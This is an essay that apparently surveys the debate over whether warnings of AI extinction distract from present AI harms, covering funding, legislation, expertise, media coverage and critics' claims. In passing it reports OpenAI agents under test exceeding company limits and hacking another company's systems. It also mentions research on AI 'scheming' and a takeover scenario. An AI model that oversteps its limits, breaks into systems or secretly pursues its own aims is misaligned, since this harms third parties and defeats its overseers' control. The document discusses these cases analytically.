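Swoboda and colleagues note that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive funding. The Ford Foundation, a large American charity, has increased its annual support for two of the best-known groups. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the extinction warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

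These grants rule out the simplest prediction, that money for work on present harms would disappear as soon as extinction became a popular topic. They are weaker evidence about small organisations that journalists don't contact. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have begun before the warnings.

Critics can reply that the existential-risk side gained far more. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. But this took money from work on present harms only if ministers would otherwise have spent it on, say, research on discrimination rather than cybersecurity or roads. Silva and Oduro's counts of research papers show safety papers growing rapidly while the share of ethics papers stayed roughly level, which looks more like safety research expanding than ethics research shrinking.

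### What the law protects people from

Recent laws cover both present harms and possible future catastrophes, although legislatures have limited time and one subject could easily crowd out the other. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some current uses of AI, including software that judges employees' emotions. Since August 2025, it has also required companies that make the most powerful general models to assess large-scale risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of them.

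California's legislature passed two AI laws in one session, and the governor signed them within two weeks of each other in autumn 2025. One requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks. The other requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. This suggests that concern about catastrophe did not take up the time these legislators needed to address present harms.

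The White House commitments of autumn 2026 are harder to classify. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The auditors could look for discrimination, signs that a model might escape control, or both. What they look for will depend largely on the minimum standards for internal controls, due at the end of January 2027.

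Some politicians have repeated the critics' warning. A committee of the British House of Lords said that policymakers must not let exaggerated fears about human survival distract them from more immediate problems. It named cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term security risks. But a focus on present harms may still overlook some of the people harmed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate about utopia and doom nor the focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do in poorer countries. Misinformation campaigns in Kenya, for instance, were doing damage before large language models existed.

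### What happened when officials lost interest

Official interest in extinction risk from AI fell in 2025, which provides a rough test of whether concern about extinction had been holding back protection against present harms. If it had, that protection should have grown afterward.

The fall is easy to document. In January President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. In February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days later, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

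Protection against discrimination did not increase in its place. Biden's order had covered bias, so when Trump revoked it, that protection ended too. When Britain renamed its institute, it also dropped bias from the institute's work. In July the White House called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. In December Trump signed an order attacking state AI laws and singling out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination.

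Some other protections did grow. In May Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. California's chatbot law followed in October. But parents and politicians of both parties were alarmed about children, which explains these laws better than a decline in talk about extinction would. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans hardly ever searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Even Trump's December order proposed leaving the states' child-safety laws alone.

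In 2025, concern about extinction and protection against discrimination both declined, probably because the same governments wanted faster growth and fewer rules. Critics and people who fear extinction were both losing to those governments, so neither group seems to have gained at the other's expense.

One year can't settle the matter, especially a year in which the United States changed its government. Laws also take years to write. The most plausible remaining version of the distraction argument is that politicians were unusually willing to regulate AI in 2023 and 2024, and that people who talked about extinction used up that opportunity. Biden's executive order counts against this argument, because it addressed both kinds of harm during the same period. But an executive order is easier to revoke than a statute, and Congress passed no broad law on discrimination by AI in those two years.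 It is doubtful that Congress would have passed one if nobody had mentioned extinction, since it had passed none before 2023 either.

### Evidence that could settle it

Experiments on individuals can't show what happens inside institutions. Suppose that every voter worries equally about wrongful arrests and extinction, both before and after a warning about extinction. A committee with time for four hearings on AI might still switch from three on arrests and one on extinction to the reverse, because its chair has met a famous scientist. A survey would find no change in opinion, even though people at risk of wrongful arrest had lost two hearings. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly take Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but consider the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulation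 an open question.

Researchers could study those effects directly. Parliaments publish their calendars and witness lists, so they could count the hours of hearings on each kind of harm before and after May 2023. Foundations could also open their records of rejected applications, which published grant lists leave out. Those records would show whether projects on discrimination began losing funding to projects on extinction.

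News coverage offers the best opportunity to test for distraction, because big warnings sometimes arrive without notice. Coxon's resignation in September 2026, for example, was unrelated to how many people a faulty algorithm harmed that week. A researcher could use the OECD's database of nearly 19,000 dated events to find similar ones, such as deepfake scams of about the same size, from just before and just after the resignation, and compare their coverage. If the later events got much less, the resignation probably pushed them out of the news. The length of the gap would also matter, since a week of distraction is much less serious than a year of it.

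### When attention ought to move

A shift in attention is a distraction only if the old subject deserved the attention more. A doctor who leaves a patient with a sprained ankle to treat one with a heart attack isn't distracted. Whether present harms deserve more attention than extinction depends partly on how likely extinction is.

Price thinks the editors of *Nature* overlooked that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could cause a leak. NASA's management had put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about one in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggests aviation as a very rough guide. With about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious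 accidents a year, the risk is about one in ten million per flight. The editors would have needed extraordinary confidence to tell people to stop talking about extinction, and Price doubts that they had consulted enough experts to justify that confidence.

A familiar objection is that this rule would let anyone demand attention by inventing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Price answers that many leading scientists take extinction from AI seriously and give it probabilities that are far from tiny. That is a good answer to people who want to silence the subject, but it shows only that extinction deserves some attention, not how much.

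*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the one-sentence statement, adds that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. A committee should judge a topic by how much good the next hearing on it would do. After nine hearings on extinction and none on wrongful arrests, a tenth on arrests might do more good, even if extinction is the greater danger. Price wants people who work on short-term and long-term risks to cooperate. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also take extinction seriously while arguing that people should discuss present harms too. Neither position requires the committee to spend its tenth hearing on extinction.

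## Who is treated as an expert on AI

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, said on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligent system, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* answered "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton told the programme that this figure was "not unreasonable".

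Philip Ball and Emily Bender both object that reporters assumed people who build AI know what it will do to society. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but calls the media "ill-equipped" to handle their claims. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked another company. Ball says he could have given that answer without ever having worked at a laboratory. He also wanted someone to ask Hubinger where the 10% came from.

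### What an insider knows

People who build AI know things that others don't. Marcus says Coxon was qualified to speak about some of his claims but not others, and complains that the media rarely makes this distinction. Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, so he could testify to what his colleagues believed, but he had no comparable experience of how governments behave in an emergency.

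An estimate of the chance of extinction needs both kinds of knowledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody sees a 50% chance that companies will build a superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that it would then try to take control, and a 40% chance that people would fail to stop it. The chance of catastrophe is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%.

An engineer may have a lot to say about the first two figures. The third depends on armies, electricity companies and politicians. If a historian persuaded the forecaster to lower it to 10%, the result would fall to 2.5%. Hubinger may have reasoned differently, but anyone who makes such an estimate has to assume something about the people who would try to prevent the disaster.

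The hacking incident also shows why it helps to ask more than one kind of expert. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, which helps to explain how the break-in happened. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich noticed that an outside report described the software agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" but didn't use similar language for the company, which has its own norms and ethics. This helps to explain why a reader of the report might forget to ask who was responsible.

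Deference to insiders can't fully explain the attention Coxon got, because more senior insiders had said much the same and got far less. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's 100 million views with 6.1 million for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. A July 2026 letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing AI development also got less attention, though more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist.

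Lichtenberg offers two explanations. The first is that by September most Americans opposed the rapid building of data centres, so they were ready to believe the worst of the companies behind them. The second is that attention brings more attention, because people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this an availability cascade. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence of whether Coxon was right. If the first explanation is correct, a warning that many critics dislike spread partly because of anger about electricity bills, an issue those critics had wanted people to take more seriously.

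The critics were making this complaint before this episode. They blame the low status of their fields, reporters' choice of sources, how the AI safety field is organised, and a shortage of money and places to publish.

### Computer scientists and "domain experts"

Computer scientists who work with people from other professions often call them "domain experts". On this view, a radiologist knows X-rays and a judge knows law, while the computer scientist knows something that applies everywhere. In her February 2026 lecture, Bender asked humanities scholars to resist this "logic of domains", a phrase she takes from a 2019 paper by Ribes and colleagues. She argues that knowing how to automate things is one kind of expertise among many.

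The label "AI" matters in an argument. If a teacher objects to tutoring software, the seller can answer that she is only trying to protect her job. He seems to have less at stake in her school because his product is also supposed to work in hospitals and law firms, but he profits if the school buys it. Bender adds that sellers can use one product's success to promote another. As long as people call both protein-folding models and chatbots "AI", success with the first makes it harder to criticise the second.

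Bender also describes a hierarchy of knowledge, in which universities and governments value science and engineering above the humanities. Ball gives two examples of the influence of scientific prestige. Hinton is a Nobel laureate, but according to Ball his claims about machine consciousness make cognitive scientists despair. Demis Hassabis, another laureate, forecasts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, to the dismay of people who develop drugs. Senator Bernie Sanders told *Newsnight* that anyone who ignored such experts would have to be a "moron". These examples show that famous scientists are heard on subjects outside their field, but they don't show that historians would otherwise have been invited to speak.

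Critics sometimes go beyond their own expertise too. Bender condemns the environmental damage done by data centres, but her training in syntax and sociolinguistics qualifies her to explain how people get meaning from a sentence, not to measure that damage. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of AI at the University of California, Los Angeles, says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that policymakers should consult people who study the social side of AI "equally, if not first". That is good advice for predicting what an algorithm will do to people claiming welfare, but less so for judging whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

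### Whom reporters call

British reporters relied heavily on the AI industry years before ChatGPT. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, written for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about the industry's products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as came from universities. Some of the university sources would have been computer scientists, so people who study society had an even smaller share. Most of this coverage was about new products, however, and it doesn't show whom reporters would have consulted about extinction.

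Ahmed's newer but rougher estimate is that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. She worries that readers will mistake their views for the consensus. A fifth is a high share for a field that, by Silva and Oduro's narrow definition, produced 6.4% of the papers at ten leading AI conferences in 2025. But *TIME* was choosing influential people, not a representative sample of researchers. It also chose Bender, whom it introduced as a linguist who doesn't consider herself an AI researcher.

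Ahmed is also concerned that philanthropists pay for fellowships that place journalists in major newsrooms, and that some of these journalists arrive with ideas they got from AI safety. This could affect coverage, but showing that it does would require comparing the fellows' articles with those of their colleagues. At least one outlet has criticised the field that funds it. The main funder of *Transformer*, a publication about AI, is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also a leading funder of AI safety. *Transformer* nonetheless published *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a long article on the field's failure to engage with outsiders.

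A researcher could test Ball's complaint by repeating the Reuters Institute's count on articles from September 2026, with separate categories for engineers, sociologists, historians and linguists. The researcher could also record what reporters asked each of them. A sociologist who gets one sentence at the end of an article about Coxon appears in the news but has little chance to change what readers think.

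### Forums, forecasts and prizes

An epistemic community is a network of people who share values and methods for producing and judging knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues applied the term to AI safety in a 2024 paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They imagine a computer science student who worries about the consequences of AI, joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and starts following online forums. The community's career advice steers such people towards jobs. Forecasters publish estimates of when very powerful AI will arrive, researchers write papers about making it safe, and donors offer prizes for work on questions they consider important. Members who take jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations bring these ideas with them.

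People outside the community may help it without meaning to. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors had accepted money from a fund set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried to take a semester off from teaching and do research. According to Ahmed, they treated the money as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. In the same conversation, Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society said nonprofits connected with effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress.

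Universities also give career advice, award prizes and publish papers, so these practices aren't suspicious in themselves. It matters more whether outsiders can correct the community's mistakes, and Transformer gives reasons to doubt that they can. Researchers who want to join the online AI Alignment Forum must first earn the trust of existing members. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

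Such habits can affect the results. The article describes a paper about research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The paper found that a small, overlapping group had written most of the studies that claimed to find scheming. It raised the concern that the field could repeat the mistakes of ape language research fifty years ago, when scientists saw in the animals' behaviour what they hoped to see. The paper called for stricter standards of evidence because it took the danger of scheming seriously.

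The history of AI safety makes it harder to accuse the field of simply pushing other people out. Until quite recently, most academics considered it "very fringe", in Krueger's words. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel toward religious recruiters. Researchers who feared extinction built their own institutions partly because universities didn't welcome them, and partly because people who expect superintelligence within a few years don't want to wait months for journal review. They developed their insular habits as outsiders and kept many of them after they gained money and influence.

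### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far AI safety and AI ethics have separated. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 computer science conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged relevant. Of these, they classified 2,874 as safety papers because they matched only safety keywords, 2,959 as ethics papers because they matched only ethics keywords, and 609 as mixed.

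They then looked at co-authorship, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same camp.

Some of these collaborations would have happened even if researchers had ignored the division. Among researchers with at least two papers, 1,233 had worked only on safety and 1,003 only on ethics, or about 55% and 45% of the two groups combined. If they had picked co-authors from these groups at random, about half of the pairs would have come from the same camp (0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.5). Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels many times and almost never got a figure as high as the real one. They also found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the camps.

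The division is less complete than it appears from the 83.1% figure. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 had a mixed record, so about half don't clearly belong to either camp.

The study also doesn't show that one camp is excluding the other. The two produced about the same number of papers, and ethics researchers, too, wrote mostly with one another. The data includes only people who had published at a computer science conference, so a historian who writes books about AI wouldn't appear in it. The study therefore can't show how much computer scientists work with people in the humanities.

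### Grants for the humanities

In 2024 the National Endowment for the Humanities, an American federal agency, awarded $2.72 million to five university centres for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI. Each received about $500,000 for its first three years, according to *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape* (Leonard, 2024). The Mellon Foundation, a private charity, had given $1.3 million to a network of universities in Atlanta and $1.2 million to Lake Forest College in Illinois. These grants total about $5.2 million. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving has spent more than $205 million, about forty times as much, on what it calls "navigating transformative AI".

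That comparison makes the funding gap look larger than it is. Leonard lists other grants, and AI safety researchers have to pay engineers and rent computers, while a historian mostly needs time. Ten philanthropies also promised $200 million in 2023 for work on present harms. But a group that investigates biased software can apply for that money more easily than a literary scholar can, so the shortage is probably worse in the humanities than among critics of AI generally.

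The National Endowment for the Humanities expected to fund five more centres in 2025, but in April of that year the Trump administration cancelled more than 1,400 of the agency's grants, most of them unrelated to AI. The cuts weakened the humanities as a whole. There is little reason to think the administration was targeting critics of existential-risk framing, since its own officials disliked that framing too.

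Grants also influence which questions people ask. Leonard contrasts the humanities centres with institutes funded by the National Science Foundation, which in 2023 asked applicants for new methods of "strengthening AI". One of those institutes studies how policymakers can foster trust in AI systems. Leonard points out that this seems to rule out the possibility that people would be better off distrusting the systems. Gebru similarly complained to Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that a "corporate-driven agenda" leads researchers to ask what they could do with all the data and chips in the world.

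Humanities scholars have also made their work on AI hard to find. Leonard, who wants more of this research, reports that many projects were barely present on the web and that journals put much of the work behind paywalls. Some projects announced conferences but never published an account of them. None of the three co-directors of the new centre at the University of Oklahoma had published scholarly work on AI. Leonard also notes that scholars who argue that AI is less revolutionary than its promoters claim rely on public excitement about it to attract funding.

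### What reviewers told the critics

Some critics say that their work is unwelcome in computer science publications. In 2024 Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, which included Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL and the paper by Ahmed and her colleagues. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists appear to limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications.

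The editors' evidence comes partly from rejected papers. After a conference rejected one of her own, Burrell asked around for other unpublished papers. The editors also asked contributors for earlier reviews of their papers. Metcalf told Hendrix that many reviewers had said something like "don't name power", or had complained that a paper was too negative about the community or generalised too much about people.

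Burrell looked for papers that had not found a publisher, so she was bound to find some with discouraging reviews. To show that reviewers treat this subject unfairly, the editors would have needed to compare these reviews with reviews of equally good papers on other subjects. A reviewer who says that a paper generalises too much may also be right, and Ozy Brennan made a similar criticism of TESCREAL. The contributors to the special issue then reviewed one another's work, so they had sympathetic readers but probably fewer hostile ones, a weakness the Alignment Forum shares.

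The evidence is stronger on what companies do to their own researchers. Google dismissed Gebru during a dispute over the stochastic parrots paper, though the paper still appeared at a computer science conference in 2021. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts for unflattering implications. Some researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass this review. Another former researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides.

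This supports Burrell and Metcalf's general point about industry power. But OpenAI's reviewers also restricted people who worked on AI safety, so companies don't simply favour those who warn about the future over those who criticise the present.

### Critics in the press, and a pope

Critics who have trouble with conference reviewers have found newspapers and broadcasters much more receptive. The website of Bender and Hanna's book, *The AI Con*, lists 2025 interviews with the *Financial Times*, KQED and the Australian broadcaster ABC. Gebru won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award, often called the "Alternative Nobel". In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused company leaders of marketing their systems as "all-knowing" while lobbying to regulate themselves.

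They also got a quick hearing after Coxon resigned. On 14 September, less than a week after his post became news, Ball's first article appeared in *The New World*, a British magazine, and Lennard (2026) made the distraction argument in *The Intercept*, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Left-wing editors didn't all agree with it. The same day, *The Nation* published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

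Pope Leo XIV had a much larger potential audience than any of them, since the Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members. He devoted his first encyclical, a formal papal letter on Catholic teaching, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. It was published in May 2026 as *Magnifica Humanitas*. In October he told a group of AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the institutions to put them into practice are missing. Leo isn't a critic of existential-risk framing, but he relies on theology and philosophy, and people listened to him despite his lack of technical credentials.

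Swoboda and colleagues found the distraction argument common in the press but rare in academic papers, which suggests that critics are better represented in journalism than in scholarship. Burrell and Metcalf might answer that reviewers kept the argument out of the journals. Or perhaps few critics had worked it out carefully enough to submit, since many stated it in a sentence or two.

People who appear in the news can still be given unequal standing. TIME calls Bender one of the industry's "most formidable critics", a compliment that defines her by what she opposes, while reporters introduced Hubinger by his job. A viewer who hears an engineer and then a critic may take the engineer's view as information and the critic's as a reaction to it, even if both have equal time.

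### Other reasons officials might not listen

Some of the critics' advice is hard to act on, an objection Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument". An engineer can test whether a model refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, but may not know what to change when told that a system should be just. The objection is unfair to many of the critics, though. Gebru and colleagues asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data, which a legislator could write into a bill more easily than an instruction to align a superintelligence.

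Vocabulary is another obstacle. Leonard explains the field by quoting two scholars who study AI "as concept, ideology, and dispositif". "Dispositif" is a French philosophical term for the combination of institutions, practices and ideas through which power works, and a busy legislative aide is unlikely to look it up. AI safety researchers also use plenty of jargon, such as "mechanistic interpretability", but people can understand a warning that AI could kill everyone without knowing those terms.

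Even the word "AI" may be weakening the critics' case. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) observe that protesters carry pictures of killer robots and surveillance cameras, as well as statistics about the water chatbots use. These are complaints about different technologies with different owners. Luccioni and LaCroix think, as Suchman does, that attacking "AI" in general helps the companies. They add that policies meant to govern such a vague category will fail. Leonard similarly advises scholars to write "transformer-based language models" when that is what they mean.

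Some critics would also rather not debate on the terms they are offered. In her lecture, Bender urged scholars to resist calls to use AI in teaching and research, because each refusal makes the next one easier. She cited writing scholars who say their refusal is based on what they know about rhetoric and composition, not fear of technology. When Hendrix asked what vision of the future might replace Silicon Valley's, Burrell answered, "We're not playing that game." She wanted engineers to build tools for particular problems instead. Torres, however, thought there might be some merit in the complaint that the left lacks an equally compelling vision.

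People are entitled to reject a badly framed question, but a minister who needs an answer quickly will ask someone else. Refusing to use AI systems also makes it harder to notice when they improve, and critics' mistaken claims about what AI can't do have given technical experts a reason to discount the critics' other claims. Bender has taken part in a public debate on chatbots, however, so she hasn't withdrawn from argument altogether.

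These explanations don't rule out exclusion. An official may ignore one sociologist's report because it is full of jargon, and another's clearly written report because the sociologist isn't an engineer. To separate these reasons, researchers could send officials the same recommendation under different names, one a professor of computer science and the other a professor of English, and compare the replies.

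### Being heard and having influence

A person can be heard without having influence, because others may learn what she thinks but not act differently as a result. Bernie Sanders distrusts billionaires as much as the critics do, and their arguments were easy for him to find, but he still came to fear extinction. In May 2026, Nathalie Maréchal said on Bender and Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that he had bought the idea "hook, line, and sinker". Sanders had stressed that the warning was "not just Bernie Sanders talking", which suggests that other people's authority mattered to him.

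However, some critics have worked inside government. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the concentration of power in a few technology companies. Leonard notes that both had recently served as senior advisers on AI at the Federal Trade Commission, the American agency for consumer protection and competition. Ahmed has worked with the European Commission and the US State Department. People in these roles have a better chance of affecting a decision than podcast guests do, though holding such a role doesn't prove that anyone followed their advice.

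Opponents of data centres have had more visible success. Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Scholars who study AI's use of land and energy deserve little of the credit, because residents didn't need academic research to know about noise or electricity bills. But these decisions show that politicians will act on material harms when the people affected can identify a specific project and vote.

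Insiders who warn of extinction often fail to change anything. Leike and Sharma resigned publicly, but their former employers kept building more powerful systems. Senator Ted Cruz sounded alarmed after Coxon's warning, but he still has to decide what to vote for. To assess Hubinger's 10% estimate, he could ask an engineer what the most advanced systems can do, and ask a historian of emergencies and a power grid operator how people might stop such a system.

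## Whether the critique holds as AI becomes more capable

Progress in language models can disprove the claim that they can't reason, but not the claim that xAI's turbines pollute the air in Southaven, because the exhaust is the same whatever the chips are computing. Critics often make both claims in one article, and a reader who sees the first disproved may reject the second as well.

One way to sort the critics' claims is to ask which would still hold if AI could do everything its makers promise. Morris (2026), a computer scientist, offers a vocabulary for this in *VET*, which describes what people say about AI by its valence (roughly, whether they think AI is good or bad), effectiveness (roughly, how well they think it works) and trajectory (roughly, where they think it is heading). Two of the positions in *VET*, "doom" and "denial", can sound alike because both are hostile to AI, but people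 who hold them disagree about how well it works or ever will.

### Claims that better models have damaged

The best-known claim that depends on AI being weak is the "stochastic parrot" argument that language models only recombine text. Bender and Hanna (2026) maintained this view in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a podcast episode from May. Bender described AI agents as "synthetic text extruding machines" that take "random actions" in the world when people connect them to other software. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk calls the parrot argument "dismissive sloganeering" presented as technical insight.

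Mathematics is a good test because a proof is either valid or not. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to resolve since 1859.

A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis could not have copied the proof from its training data, since nobody had written one. A defender of the "stochastic parrot" view can reply that the proof would still combine symbols and techniques the model met in training, but human mathematicians also build proofs from what they have learned. If recombining text can settle the Riemann hypothesis, we can't infer what a model is unable to do from the claim that it only recombines text. The argument that AI could cause extinction doesn't depend on whether the model understands its proof.

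In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) retells a scenario attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis seizes the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. AI has now helped to prove the hypothesis without taking over resources in this way. This doesn't refute the scenario, because Minsky's machine was far more powerful than any current system, but it does show that a system can excel at a task without behaving like the machine in the scenario.

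In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis made a more detailed case that AI is weak. He wrote that the extinction argument requires sustained self-improvement by AI, autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that engineers can't fix, and that nobody had observed any of the three. In his account, experiments in self-improvement had produced modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off, and human researchers had come up with every major new design between 2023 and 2025.

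El Louadi also argued that progress was becoming more expensive. He put annual spending on research and development at $52 billion in 2020 and a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. The smaller gains were weak evidence even then, because scores are capped at 100% and a model that already gets 90% can't gain 16 points.

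A year later, his three conditions look different from one another. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so it now helps to make better AI, but it may not be able to run the whole process. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that AI agents wrote when told to do open-ended research. The researchers see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved very fast, and messier tasks. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

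In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond the limits the company had set and broke into another company's systems, which bears on strategic awareness. El Louadi had called current models "narrow" and said they lacked the properties that would make catastrophe plausible. That claim is much harder to defend after the July incident. His last condition, a misaligned system that kills people and that engineers can't correct, has not been met. But waiting to see such a system would be unwise, because by then the catastrophe might have begun.

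El Louadi wrote that sixty years without evidence ought to make people more sceptical of extinction. This reasoning is sound, but it also applies in reverse. If the absence of AI-driven research and runaway agents lowered the probability of extinction in 2025, their partial appearance in 2026 should raise it, though by how much is debatable.

### Claims that don't need weak AI

El Louadi also claimed that four companies control 90% of the computing power for AI, and that the largest ones gain immunity from regulators by posing as the only credible guardians of safety. Both claims can hold even if AI becomes very capable, and the more AI can do, the bigger a problem it is for a few companies to control it.

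The argument about material harms still holds in part. More capable AI attracts more customers, which increases demand for chips and electricity. It also brings larger benefits, so critics who say the harms outweigh them have to reassess that claim, but people living beside the turbines that supply the electricity have the same complaint as before. The argument that executives warn about existential risk out of self-interest becomes stronger in one way and weaker in another. Executives have more money at stake as their products improve, which is a reason for suspicion, but a warning about a product's powers is less likely to be advertising if the product has those powers.

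The argument about expertise becomes stronger as AI becomes more capable. When AI could do little, the main uncertainty was technical, so engineers were the obvious people to ask. Once it can do a great deal, more depends on how armies, courts and employers use it, and historians and sociologists understand that better than engineers do.

Criticisms of the framing don't depend on models being weak either. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, holds that the term "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies, which could be true even if each of them worked perfectly. After the July incident and Coxon's resignation, Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that panic about "rogue synthetic minds" and utopian hype both rely on broken metaphors, which misdirect public concern and lead to bad laws. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI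 as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a scandal that a 1990s science-fiction dream still shapes debate. But a metaphor can mislead people about minds and still direct their attention to a real event, such as the break-in, that somebody had to deal with.

Lee Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype", avoids the question of what models can do. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". This claim is about users, so it could remain true even of a very powerful product. But it offers little reassurance about agents, since those that broke out in July did not depend on user adoption to do so.

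### The split on the left

In late April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI". His guests were Max Tegmark, the AI professor David Krueger, and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Sanders said the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes", and asked why governments had not agreed on a treaty, as they had for nuclear weapons. Tegmark told the audience to visit a zoo and see whether the smartest species was in the cages. Krueger said the danger came from agents, which companies design to work for long periods without supervision, rather than chatbots.

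Bender and Hanna discussed clips from the panel with Nathalie Maréchal, who studies technology policy. All three were appalled, and some of their objections would apply to any AI. Maréchal pointed out that nobody talks about nuclear weapons as if the bombs made decisions, whereas the panel held AI responsible instead of the people who build, sell and deploy it. Hanna doubted that the more intelligent party always dominates, and Bender added that viruses and bacteria can kill people too. This is a good answer to Tegmark's zoo argument, but it also implies that AI could be dangerous even if it isn't intelligent.

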